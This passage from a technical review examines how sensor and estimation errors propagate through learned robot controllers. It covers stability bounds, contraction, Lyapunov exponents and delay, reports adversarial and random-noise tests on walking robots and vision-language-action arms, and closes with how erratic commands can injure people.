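which is the worst lasting tilt. The table also shows the tilt for three particular patterns of error. The last column gives the standard deviation of the tilt when each error takes a random value between −1° and 1°.

| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | Worst tilt | Constant error of 1° | Error alternating between 1° and −1° | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
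| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3° | 3° | 0.16° | 0.40° |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2° | 1.2° | 1.2° | 0.69° |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 21° | 1.1° | 21° | 2.8° |

With k = 0.1, the controller barely reacts to sensor errors, but it is too weak to hold the robot up. The tilt grows by 10% per cycle even with perfect sensors. At 50 cycles per second, a tilt of 0.01° reaches 1.2° after one second, and the robot falls over during the next second.

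With k = 2.1, the controller overcorrects. If an upright robot's tilt reading is 1° too low, the controller tips it to 2.1°. If the next reading is 1° too high, the controller receives 3.1° and pushes the robot past upright to −4.0°. If the errors keep alternating, the robot tilts to 5.7°, then −7.2°, and eventually swings 21° in each direction.

A controller for an unstable robot must therefore be sensitive enough to stabilise it but not so sensitive that it amplifies noise. If a tilt grows by a factor a per cycle without control, the gain must exceed a − 1. A controller that ignores its sensors is the smoothest possible, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it lets this robot fall. Real robots usually fall more slowly than the one in the example. The tilt of a weight balanced on a one-metre rod grows by about 6.5% per 20-millisecond cycle, so the minimum gain in the same units is 0.065.

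The best gain also depends on the pattern of the errors. A gain of 0.3 gives a smaller typical tilt than 1.2 when the errors are random, but a larger one when the error is constant. A designer who tests only with random noise may choose a gain too low for the persistent errors of a real state estimator.

### Error growth in a general robot

The same reasoning extends to a robot with many joints. Suppose two runs start from the same state, one with perfect readings and one with observation errors of at most δ. Let xₜ now be the distance between the two runs' states at cycle t, and let L be the controller's Lipschitz constant. The observations in the two runs differ by at most xₜ + δ, so the actions differ by at most L·(xₜ + δ).

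The robot's dynamics turn a state and an action into the next state. Suppose they enlarge a difference in state by at most a factor A and a difference in action by at most a factor B. Then

xₜ₊₁ ≤ A·xₜ + B·L·(xₜ + δ) = (A + B·L)·xₜ + B·L·δ

The growth factor per cycle is g = A + B·L. Starting from x₀ = 0 and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

xₜ ≤ B·L·δ·(gᵗ − 1)/(g − 1)

The bound levels off at B·L·δ/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows exponentially if g is above 1. The controller's sensitivity L appears twice in the inequality because the controller reacts both to the new sensor error and to the deviation caused by earlier errors.

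A published version of this bound leaves out the reaction to earlier deviations. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, studied simulated humanoid robots walking on rough ground and derived a limit on how much return observation noise can cost over H steps:

loss of return ≤ O(H·L_r·L_f^H)·M·δ

Here L_r and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the dynamics, and M bounds the controller's Jacobian, so it plays the role of L. The appendix correctly limits the difference in action to M·(xₜ + δ). Substituting that into the dynamics should give xₜ₊₁ ≤ L_f·(xₜ + M·xₜ + M·δ), but the printed line is xₜ₊₁ ≤ L_f·(xₜ + M·δ). It omits the feedback term M·xₜ, so the growth factor is L_f instead of L_f·(1 + M).

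The printed inequality can fail. Suppose a robot's next state is its current state plus the action, so L_f is 1, and a faulty controller pushes the robot in the direction of the observed deviation, by half its size, so M is 0.5. With a constant sensor error of size 1, the inequality limits the deviation to 5 after ten steps, but the actual deviation is about 57.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that noise reduces the return only in proportion to M. With the missing term restored, the rate of exponential growth also increases with M. For L_f = 1.05, M = 5 and 50 steps, restoring the term raises the exponential part of the bound from about 11 to about 10^40. We can't learn much from either version of the bound about a robot that walks well.

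### Why these bounds are loose for a stable gait

The bounds add up the sizes of effects and ignore their directions. In the one-number example, A is 1.2, B is 1 and L is k, so the bounds use a growth factor of 1.2 + k. The controller pushes against the tilt, so the true factor is 1.2 − k. With k = 1.2, the bound after ten cycles is about 5,400°, but the actual tilt never exceeds 1.2°.

With more than one dimension, a deviation can grow briefly and then vanish. Suppose p is a body's displacement from its intended path and v is its speed away from it, in suitable units, and that at each cycle

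pₜ₊₁ = 0.5·pₜ + 2·vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = 0.5·vₜ

A push that sets v to 1 moves the body to a displacement of 2. The displacement stays at 2 for one more cycle, falls to 1.5 and then 1, and is 0.04 after ten cycles. A single cycle of these dynamics can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 2.12, so a bound that applies this factor ten times allows a deviation of about 1,800.

A gait also has phases that amplify errors and phases that reduce them. For example, if deviations grow by 10% per cycle for 10 cycles of a 27-cycle stride and shrink by 10% per cycle for the other 17, a deviation will be 43% of its original size by the end of the stride. A worst-case bound that assumes 10% growth in all 27 cycles would give a 13-fold increase.

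### When exponential growth is real

Errors can still grow exponentially under a smooth controller. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for controllers that learn only from an expert's demonstrations. In the paper's examples, the expert is smooth, and the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. If the learned controller is also smooth and always gives the same action in the same state, its error when it runs can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

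The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each system has its own expert, whose controller would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth controller that imitates the demonstrations makes at least one of the systems unstable, and the controller's small errors then compound.

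Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind, in which a network trained by behaviour cloning moved further and further off course. Applying no control or random control caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned controller. Executing four or eight actions between observations reduced the problem by interrupting the loop that amplified the errors. They also proved that demonstrations covering a sufficiently wide spread of states would avoid it.

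These results show that a smooth controller can make a stable machine unstable, so an engineer has to analyse the controller and the robot together. They are worst-case results about specially constructed systems, and they assume that the learner does not know the dynamics, so a typical imitation-trained robot may not behave this way.

### Contraction

A closed loop is contracting if any two of its runs approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, contrast this with Lyapunov's older method, which usually tests whether a system approaches a particular point or path. If the distance between two runs shrinks by a factor κ < 1 per cycle and disturbances add at most b, then

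dₜ ≤ κᵗ·d₀ + b/(1 − κ)

The effect of the starting difference d₀ dies out, and the remaining deviation is proportional to the disturbance. In the one-number example, κ is |1.2 − k| and b is k, which again gives the formula for the worst tilt. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat a neural network's learning error as another disturbance, so its effect is limited in the same way.

Engineers can choose how to measure the distance. The body with displacement p and speed v does not contract under ordinary distance, because a push first moves it further away. If speed counts ten times as much as displacement, the distance shrinks by at least 30% every cycle. Finding a suitable measure for a real robot is difficult, and researchers often search for one with numerical optimisation or a neural network.

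Zeng and colleagues tried to train contraction into a humanoid's controller. An extra network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and training penalises the network when the lists from two nearby runs do not converge. They prove that the loss of return is then at most O(η/(1 − κ)), regardless of the number of steps, where η is an upper bound on the average difference between the actual and optimal actions. But the proof assumes that η stays small throughout the run. If the robot drifts from its intended path, its actions will normally differ more and more from the optimal ones, so the assumption excludes much of the feedback that causes errors to grow.

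The penalty also applies only to training runs, and it acts on the internal list rather than the robot's body, so the results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. On uneven ground, with twice the training noise in the terrain heights, the simulated robot covered an average distance of 7.0, compared with 5.8 for a method that limits only the controller's sensitivity. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.8, so the distances overlapped in many runs.

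### Input-output gain

Contraction compares runs with each other, and input-output gain compares what enters the loop with what comes out. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, define it as the largest possible ratio

γ = ‖y‖ / ‖e‖

where e is a disturbance added to the commands, y is the system's output, and each norm is the square root of the squared signal summed over the whole run. A loop with a finite γ cannot turn a limited disturbance into an unlimited response. A sensor error of size ‖ε‖ changes the commands by at most L·‖ε‖, so it moves the output by at most γ·L·‖ε‖. For the one-number robot, γ·L equals 3, 1.2 and 21 for the three working gains, the same numbers as the worst tilts.

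*Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) uses the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a loop is stable if the robot's gain multiplied by the controller's gain is below 1. Suppose a robot's tilt halves at each cycle without control. Its gain is 2, so any controller with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 is safe, even if it pushes the wrong way. This condition is stricter than necessary for a controller that pushes the right way, which remains stable up to 1.5. If a robot falls over without control, its gain is infinite and no controller can meet the condition.

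Jin and Lavaei obtain looser limits by using more information about the system. They set a lower and upper bound on each entry of the controller's Jacobian, then solve an optimisation problem to check whether every controller within those bounds gives a finite γ. For four simulated aircraft flying in formation, a basic version of the test allowed a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.8. Accounting for which aircraft could observe each other raised the limit to 1.2, and using the signs of the Jacobian entries raised it to 2.5. For a simulated power grid, the corresponding limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1.

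The method requires a system whose linear part is already stable. The aircraft did not meet this condition, so Jin and Lavaei first added a conventional controller to stabilise them. Chaudhary and Ravindran cite this work for the claim that a smooth controller certifies a finite gain, but they leave out the condition. The one-number robot with k = 0.1 is a counterexample, since its controller is very smooth but the robot falls over even with perfect sensors.

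### Lyapunov exponents

Contraction and finite gain are hard to prove for a complex learned controller. Lyapunov exponents are easier to measure. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the exponent for two runs that start close together as

λ = (1/t)·ln(‖uₜ‖/‖u₀‖)

where u₀ is the initial difference between their states and uₜ is the difference after t steps. A positive λ means that small differences grow, and a negative λ means that they shrink. A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, and the largest one governs how quickly nearby runs separate. If the largest is positive but the sum of all of them is negative, the system is chaotic. Its runs separate exponentially but stay within a limited region.

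Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents of controllers for seven simulated tasks. The simplest task is moving a point to a target. Two others involve a pole on a cart, three a two-legged walker and one a running "cheetah". They trained the controllers with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the controller in it. For each controller, they changed the starting state by 0.0001, tracked the resulting differences for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 starting states.

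SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents on the point and pole tasks. All three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour on the walker and cheetah tasks. The table shows the results for Dreamer V3. The highest possible return is 1,000, and the last column converts each exponent into the number of steps a small difference takes to double.

| Task | Return | Largest exponent | Steps to double |
|---|---|---|---|
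| Move a point | 870 | 0.033 | 21 |
| Balance a pole | 979 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Swing up a pole | 781 | 0.015 | 47 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 |

A high return did not rule out chaos. The standing walker earned 97% of the maximum return even though small differences in its state doubled every four steps. In another test, Young and Pugeault changed the starting torso angle of a walker run by a SAC controller by 0.0005°. The runs had clearly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied significantly.

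Young and Pugeault (2026) offer an explanation in their follow-up paper, *GIFT*. The reward for walking depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so it does not directly penalize drift in other parts of the body. This drift may be harmless, as when a leg swings slightly earlier than in another run, or it may lead to falls, which they observed with a SAC controller on a simulated humanoid.

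The follow-up measured SAC again, along with PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | SAC return | SAC exponent | PPO return | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 976 | 0.066 | 961 | 0.046 |
| Walker, run | 759 | 0.084 | 656 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid, stand | 937 | 0.065 | 84 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, walk | 920 | 0.192 | 28 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, run | 282 | 0.206 | 12 | 0.010 |

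PPO's humanoid controllers had barely learned the tasks, as their returns show, even though they appear much more stable than SAC's. A low exponent is of little use if the robot does not stay up. Similarly, the 2024 paper's controller that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task.

How much a sensing error grows depends heavily on the controller, even when the robot and task stay the same. After extra training with a reward for following one successful run, the SAC humanoid walker's exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, and its return rose slightly to 940. PPO's exponent on the walking task did not improve, going from 0.046 to 0.053, a change within the margin of error.

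These measurements involve a single change to the robot's true state, followed by perfect observations. A single wrong reading has a similar effect, because it changes one action and therefore the next state. But the exponent doesn't measure the size of that first change. The one-number robot has an exponent of −0.105 with both k = 0.3 and k = 2.1, because a tilt shrinks by 10% per cycle in each case. Its worst tilt, however, is 3° with the lower gain and 21° with the higher one, because the higher gain turns the same sensor error into an action error seven times as large.

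### Delay

Delay can turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction. Suppose a body rocks back and forth once every 0.8 seconds, and its controller pushes against the tilt it observed 200 milliseconds earlier, a quarter of a cycle. When the body passes through upright, the controller is still responding to the moment of greatest tilt. It therefore pushes the body in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the rocking.

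If the controller of the one-number robot receives each reading one cycle late, the tilt without any sensor error follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2·xₜ − k·xₜ₋₁

A gain of 1.2 was the best choice against worst-case errors when there was no delay. With the delay, if a push tilts an upright robot by 1°, its next tilts are 1.2°, 0.2°, −1.2°, −1.7°, −0.6°, 1.3° and 2.3°, and the swings keep growing until it falls.

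Delay reduces the highest usable gain but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The maximum is 2.2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one cycle, and about 0.57 with two. With a delay of five cycles, no gain works. A controller can do better if it also uses its past actions to predict the present tilt, which is one reason to include previous commands in the observation. But the prediction must be accurate, and it adds another source of error.

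### Contact

The bounds above assume that a small difference in state or action causes a limited difference in the next state. Contact with the ground can break this assumption. Suppose a robot places its foot at the edge of a step 15 cm high. In one run the foot catches the edge, and in another it lands 1 mm further back, slips off and drops to the ground. The 1 mm difference has grown to 150 mm, a factor of 150. If the runs had differed by 0.1 mm, the factor would have been 1,500. At an ideal sharp edge the factor has no upper limit, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant there. Real feet and steps have rounded edges and some friction, which replace the sudden jump with a very steep change.

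Contact with the ground may contribute to the chaos that Young and Pugeault measured in the walker and cheetah, which touch the ground repeatedly. SAC and TD3 were stable on the point and pole tasks, which involve no footsteps. But the walker and cheetah also have 18 state variables instead of four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contact.

A smoother controller gives limited protection near an edge, because a tiny change in the foot's target can move the foot off the step. The terrain map may also be too coarse to locate the edge. The humanoid that Zeng and colleagues tested on stepping stones and balance beams received one height reading every 10 cm. Aiming for the middle of the step is safer. If the target is 5 cm from every edge, the step will still support the foot despite a position error of a few millimetres.

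## What happens when learned controllers receive slightly wrong inputs?

Learned controllers usually cope with small random errors in their inputs. But researchers have made capable controllers fail with errors no larger than those of ordinary sensors, by arranging the errors in an unfavourable order or combining them with other demands on the robot. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, where falls do no damage. Shi and colleagues ran the most informative test on a physical walking robot.

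### Early attacks in simulation

In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that tiny input changes can mislead networks that choose actions, a weakness already known in image classifiers. They trained networks to play Atari games from the screen image, and the scores fell sharply when they altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

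In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues extended this work to simulated robots in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their attacker could change only what the controller observed, not the robot's true state. Small, carefully chosen errors greatly reduced the returns of standard controllers. Neither experiment used a physical robot. The errors could also change completely from one step to the next, which real estimation errors rarely do.

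### Pushes that topple a simple controller

Shi and colleagues began with a simple case, in which they simulated the blind ANYmal controller of Rudin and colleagues walking forward on flat ground at a commanded 0.4 m/s and pushed the robot's body with horizontal forces of up to 100 N along each axis. For a robot of about 50 kg, 100 N is a fifth of its weight. This experiment shows how much the result depends on how the tester chooses the disturbances. It does not test input errors, because the pushes are physical and the sensor readings stay correct.

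They tried four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength whose random direction changes every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues then trained a second network, called an adversary, to choose pushes within the same limits based on what the robot was doing, and the adversary made the robot fall every time.

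If 1,000 independent trials with random pushes produce no falls, a tester can be 95% confident that such pushes topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time. This bound does not apply to pushes with worse timing.

Engineers also test robots by hand, so Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simulated robot. Each had five minutes with a joystick to push the body and override the sideways and turning commands. Only three made the robot fall. To make the comparison fairer, the adversary in this test received no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. It still toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average, while the three successful volunteers took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. The robot also fell more violently, rolling at 5.0 rad/s, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 rad/s when the volunteers toppled it. A practised tester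 with more time might do better, but the result suggests that an engineer who pushes a robot for a while without making it fall has learned little about its worst case.

### A fall on flat ground

Shi and colleagues then tested a much stronger controller, which had helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. Its developers had trained it for caves and snowy mountains, and Shi and colleagues describe its real-world failures as rare.

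In the hardware version of the test, the adversary could add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimated roll, pitch and yaw. It could also set the velocity command to anything up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, with a turning rate of up to 0.5 rad/s. Neither input could jump, because a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. Only the orientation estimate was wrong. The velocity commands were ones an operator could legitimately give, and the robot was supposed to follow them.

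The robot fell in simulation, and the same test made the physical ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground in the laboratory. The researchers stopped that run before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up in both settings. They don't report how many hardware runs they did, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen on a real robot, but not how reliably the test causes it.

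The result also does not show that 2° is a safe limit, because Shi and colleagues scaled down errors that the adversary had learned to use at 3°. A new search restricted to 2° might have found a different sequence that worked.

They also let adversaries use each kind of disturbance alone, and added a third kind, forces of up to 15 N on the feet, which they could apply only in simulation. Within these limits, changed commands, orientation errors and foot forces did not topple the robot individually, but every combination of two did, as did all three together.

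The controller could therefore tolerate orientation errors of up to 3° while following a steady command, and it would have passed a test of sensor errors under that condition. But a working robot has to turn, stop and step on uneven ground while its estimates are wrong. Suppose a robot falls if it leans more than 10°, a hard turn makes it lean 6°, and its response to a sensor error adds 5°. It can survive either one alone, but if both happen at once it leans 11° and falls.

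The 3° limit was realistic, since it is close to the peak estimation error on a flat floor. Shi and colleagues note that errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. However, a brief peak of 3° is easier for a controller to tolerate than a sequence of errors timed to match the robot's movements.

When rewarded for causing failures other than falls, the adversary made the robot's body strike its own front leg in some simulated runs and pushed a knee motor past its torque limit in others. On simulated stairs, an adversary turned the robot to face the edge and then made it fall. The adversary's goal mattered, since one trained only to reduce the robot's walking reward did not make it fall.

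### Does random perturbation in training prevent this?

Engineers commonly vary friction, sensor noise, pushes and other conditions at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. The underground controller was trained this way, but the adversary could still topple it.

Shi and colleagues also tested the method more directly in simulation. They trained one controller without random pushes and another with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. They then trained an adversary against each controller and lowered the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed up. The controller trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than the other. An adversary limited to 100 N could still make it fall, because its training had included forces of that size but not the most dangerous sequences of them.

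Random training can miss such sequences. Suppose that a robot falls only if an error pushes it the wrong way for 20 cycles in a row, and that training chooses the error's direction, left or right, at random in each cycle. A given stretch of 20 cycles then has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of having this pattern. The training run of Rudin and colleagues lasted about 147 million simulated steps, so it would contain about 140 such stretches, perhaps too few to change the network much. A 30-cycle pattern would probably not occur at all. Holding each random error for longer would make these patterns more common, but the designer would have to know which patterns matter.

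Random training can also miss a whole class of disturbances if the designer chooses the wrong range. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by training a controller with pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind. The controller was weak against sideways pushes, and an adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes but was still weak against the mirror-image pushes to the right, which a second adversary exploited. A second round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides.

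Shi and colleagues conclude that training with random perturbations is not sufficient against learned attacks, but that the two methods complement each other. Training with random perturbations is still worth doing because it raised the force needed to topple the robot.

### Retraining with the worst cases

To repair the underground controller, Shi and colleagues kept training it in simulation and replaced the random disturbances with a learned adversary 5% of the time. They warn that the adversary causes so many falls that using it too often can make a controller overcautious.

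A new adversary then failed to topple the robot running the retrained controller. Even after the researchers raised the limit on orientation errors to 5°, the robot stayed up in simulation and on hardware, where the operator also gave it extra pushes. The retrained controller also performed better on a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, on which the original quickly lost its balance.

These gains did not noticeably reduce the controller's performance. On the four types of terrain tested, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 m/s. Average joint torque fell by 1.8 N·m on rough ground and changed by less than 0.5 N·m on the other three.

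The original weakness was therefore avoidable, even with an imperfect state estimate. But the evidence for the repair is that later searches failed to find a weakness, and they could have missed one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. Their adversaries also did not alter the controller's 208 terrain-height inputs, which the researchers consider likely to be vulnerable too.

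### Random noise in simulated robots

Adversarial errors are chosen to do the most damage, so random noise gives a better idea of how performance declines under errors that nobody has chosen. Ahn and colleagues measured this for Hopper and for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained controllers with PPO and SAC, without a smoothness penalty, then added an independent random error to every reading at every step. The first column of the table gives the largest possible error as a fraction of the reading's normal standard deviation. The other columns give the average return over ten training runs.

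| Largest error | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker, PPO | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,658 | 2,656 | 3,510 | 4,189 |
| 0.1 | 2,681 | 2,624 | 3,706 | 4,072 |
| 0.2 | 2,299 | 2,176 | 3,301 | 4,032 |
| 0.3 | 1,852 | 1,777 | 2,851 | 3,726 |
| 0.4 | 1,522 | 1,372 | 1,940 | 3,427 |
| 0.5 | 1,343 | 1,114 | 1,652 | 2,902 |

Errors of up to 0.1 made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence intervals at zero noise ranged from ±580 to ±700, much wider than the changes in the second row. Errors of 0.5 reduced the controllers' returns by 31% to 58%. A run in these tasks ends when the robot falls, so a lower return can mean an earlier fall, slower movement or both.

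The commands became rougher before the return fell. For Hopper with SAC, input errors of up to 0.1 raised the roughness score from 1.51 to 2.20, while the return barely changed. As the errors grew from 0.3 to 0.5, the return dropped from 1,777 to 1,114, but the roughness score stayed near 2.5. An engineer who monitored only roughness would have reported a problem too early and then missed most of the drop in return.

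The noise in this test took a new value at every step, so the table does not show how well these controllers would tolerate persistent errors such as bias and drift.

### How much does sensitivity explain on a real arm?

Ahn and colleagues found a much larger drop in success on the reaching task with their real Franka arm. With a tolerance of 5 cm, controllers without a smoothness penalty succeeded 88.5% of the time in simulation. The one they tested on the real arm succeeded on one of 36 targets (2.8%).

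With a tolerance of 10 cm, the ordinary controller's success rate fell by 92 percentage points from simulation to reality. Sensitivity to input errors explains part of this drop, because the arm's swinging kept it from settling near the target. Controllers trained to be smoother avoided roughly half to two-thirds of the drop.

With the 5 cm tolerance, smoothness helped far less. The smoother controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but only 0% and 16.7% of the time on the real arm. Some other problem must have kept them more than 5 cm from most targets, even when they moved steadily.

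The cameras are one likely cause. These controllers received images as well as joint readings and target coordinates, and their training had not included random changes in the scene's appearance. Real images would differ from the simulated ones in many ways at once, which is a large change in the input. Friction, calibration and the compliant control used on the real arm for safety may also have contributed. The experiment does not separate these causes. It also tested only one network per method, and the smoothness penalties may have changed other things besides sensitivity. Sensitivity probably explains much of the arm's failure to hold still near the target, but little of its failure to reach within 5 cm.

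### Small changes to what a camera-guided robot sees

Vision-language-action (VLA) models map camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", to robot actions. In the usual design, one network encodes the image, a language model combines it with the instruction, and a decoder produces the action (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). Most VLA models learn by imitating demonstrations. VLA models have far more inputs than a walking controller, since a 224 × 224-pixel colour image alone contains about 150,000 numbers.

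Researchers often test learned controllers on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, and report the percentage of tasks completed. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three well-known models with many kinds of altered images. The errors were random or fixed, not chosen to do the most harm. The table shows some results for the models before Xie and colleagues retrained them.

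| Change to the image | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| Colour changes | 66.5% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Random pixel noise | 65.5% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Rotation | 43.5% | 95.3% | 82.3% |
| Shift | 25.3% | 86.5% | 52.5% |
| Cropping | 5.3% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

Mild pixel noise made little difference, but shifting or cropping the image made OpenVLA and π0 perform much worse. A likely reason is that pixel noise changes each pixel separately and leaves objects where they are, while a shift moves every object in the image in the same direction. The arm may then reach for the wrong place, much as a constant sensor bias makes a robot lean to one side.

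The amount of noise also matters. In another comparison by Xie and colleagues, apparently with stronger noise, OpenVLA completed only 0.8% of the tasks and π0 51.4%. Success at one noise level is weak evidence of success at the next, because performance can collapse suddenly. In *StableVLA* (2026), one model completed 80% of a group of tasks with clean images, but its success rate fell to 50.2%, then 0.6%, then zero as the noise increased through three levels. A sturdier model in the same tests completed 90.4%, 89.2% and 67.8% at these levels.

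A controller that tolerates one kind of change may not tolerate another. Noisy images barely affected the OpenVLA-OFT model in the table, but when Xie and colleagues mentioned an irrelevant object in its instructions, its success rate fell to 2.3%. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a smaller model whose success rate in simulation stayed above 90% under sensor noise and changes in lighting and background. But when the tests moved the robot's starting position progressively further from normal, its success rate on one group of tasks fell from 94% to 7%. This was a real change in position, not a sensor error, so the drop shows a failure to generalise to new situations, which low sensitivity to noise does not prevent.

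Performance on clean inputs is also a poor guide to which model is more robust. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the model AVA-VLA scored 95% under normal conditions and CogACT scored 94%, but under a mixture of perturbations AVA-VLA fell to 50% and CogACT to 58%. Across the seven models in that benchmark, errors in the reported position of the robot's hand and delayed actions were among the most harmful changes. Walking robots face the same kinds of error.

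Tests on hardware are smaller. Xie and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on an AIRBOT Play arm, with ten trials for each condition.

| Change to the image | Cube onto plate | Carrot into bowl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Colour changes | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Rotation | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Changing noise | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With so few trials, only the carrot task's drop from ten successes to two is clearly larger than chance could explain. That drop is still a reason to be cautious about simulated results, because colour changes had lowered the same model's success rate by only two percentage points in simulation. However, the changes may not have been equally strong in the two settings.

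*LA4VLA* (2026) also tested a real robot with noisy images. It used three times as much noise for placing a drink as for pressing a button, because the tasks differed in how much noise they could tolerate. Under the same noise, a model without robot-related pretraining succeeded in 27.5% of trials on average, while one with standard VLA pretraining succeeded in 42.5%.

A robot's success rate can also stay the same when its motion changes. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) points out that two controllers can complete the same number of tasks under perturbation but follow paths of very different quality. An arm that swings widely before putting a cup down counts as successful, even if a person nearby would have had to step back.

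### Visible patches are a different problem

Some of the largest drops in performance occur when researchers put an object in the camera's view that they designed to confuse the model. The camera records the object correctly, and a person can see it, so these experiments test how the model responds to a misleading scene, not to a small sensor error.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed an 18 × 18 cm printed patch in front of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran 50 trials with the patch and 50 without it on each of two tasks. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

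In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a patterned sphere with a 3 cm radius. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with one model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with another.

Neither hardware experiment included an ordinary patch or a plain sphere for comparison, so some of the drop may come from any unfamiliar object being in view. The pattern probably matters, since extra objects were among the less harmful changes in *LIBERO-MOR*, but those results come from simulation.

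Yang and colleagues also found in simulation that a scene can cause failures without any attack. When they varied the lighting and materials and added irrelevant objects, but left out the sphere, one model's average success rate fell from just under 60% to about a third, and the other's fell from about three-quarters to just over a third. The sphere caused similar drops in the simple scenes.

None of these experiments measures the effect of pixel noise that is too faint to see but chosen to do harm. In principle, the worst noise pattern of a given strength must do at least as much damage as a typical random one, but the results for random noise and visible patches do not show how much more damage it does.

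### What do worst-case searches say about ordinary operation?

A successful search proves that a dangerous sequence of errors exists within the chosen limits, but not how often it will occur. In the hardware test by Shi and colleagues, the orientation errors and velocity commands had to change together at the right moments, and the adversary used the robot's current state to coordinate them. A real state estimator's errors are not timed to cause a failure. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures during operation "non-negligible", but their experiments do not establish its probability.

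Natural errors can still coincide with danger more often than they would by chance. A slipping foot can disturb the robot's balance and worsen its orientation estimate at the same time, and the operator may respond by suddenly changing the command. Suppose that large estimation errors and difficult manoeuvres each occupy 1% of a robot's working time. If they are unrelated, they coincide for about one second in every 10,000 (2.8 hours). If slipping causes both, they could coincide for one second in every 100.

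Random tests can miss failures that are rare in each trial but likely over a robot's working life. If a robot never falls in 1,000 random pushes, its fall rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that receives 100 such pushes a day would fall about twice a week. Testers need many more trials to rule out rare failures, and those trials must include errors and demands like the ones the robot will meet at work.

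A search that finds no weakness is encouraging, particularly if it allowed larger errors than the controller ordinarily receives. But each search by Shi and colleagues tended to settle on one strategy, so a designer should repeat the search with different starting points and goals.

Controllers without neural networks can have this kind of weakness too. Shi and colleagues also attacked a conventional controller for a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. That controller repeatedly plans its movements using a model of the robot's physics. Their method made it fail under the same limits on orientation errors and velocity commands.

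## When does an erratic command injure people or damage the robot?

A wrong command injures someone only if it makes the robot hit them too hard, trap them or fall on them. The danger depends heavily on how long the command lasts, because a limb needs time to pick up speed. Commands that reverse many times a second barely move a limb, so they are less dangerous to people, but they can overheat the motors and wear out the gears.

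### From a command to a moving limb

Suppose an erratic command makes a motor apply an extra 20 N·m of torque to an arm. The arm's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the arm is to turn, is 1 kg·m², so its turning rate rises by 20 rad/s every second. After one control cycle of 20 milliseconds, a point half a metre from the joint moves at 0.2 m/s. If the wrong torque lasts for five cycles, that point reaches 1 m/s. If the torque reverses every cycle, the speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s, because every second push cancels the one before it.

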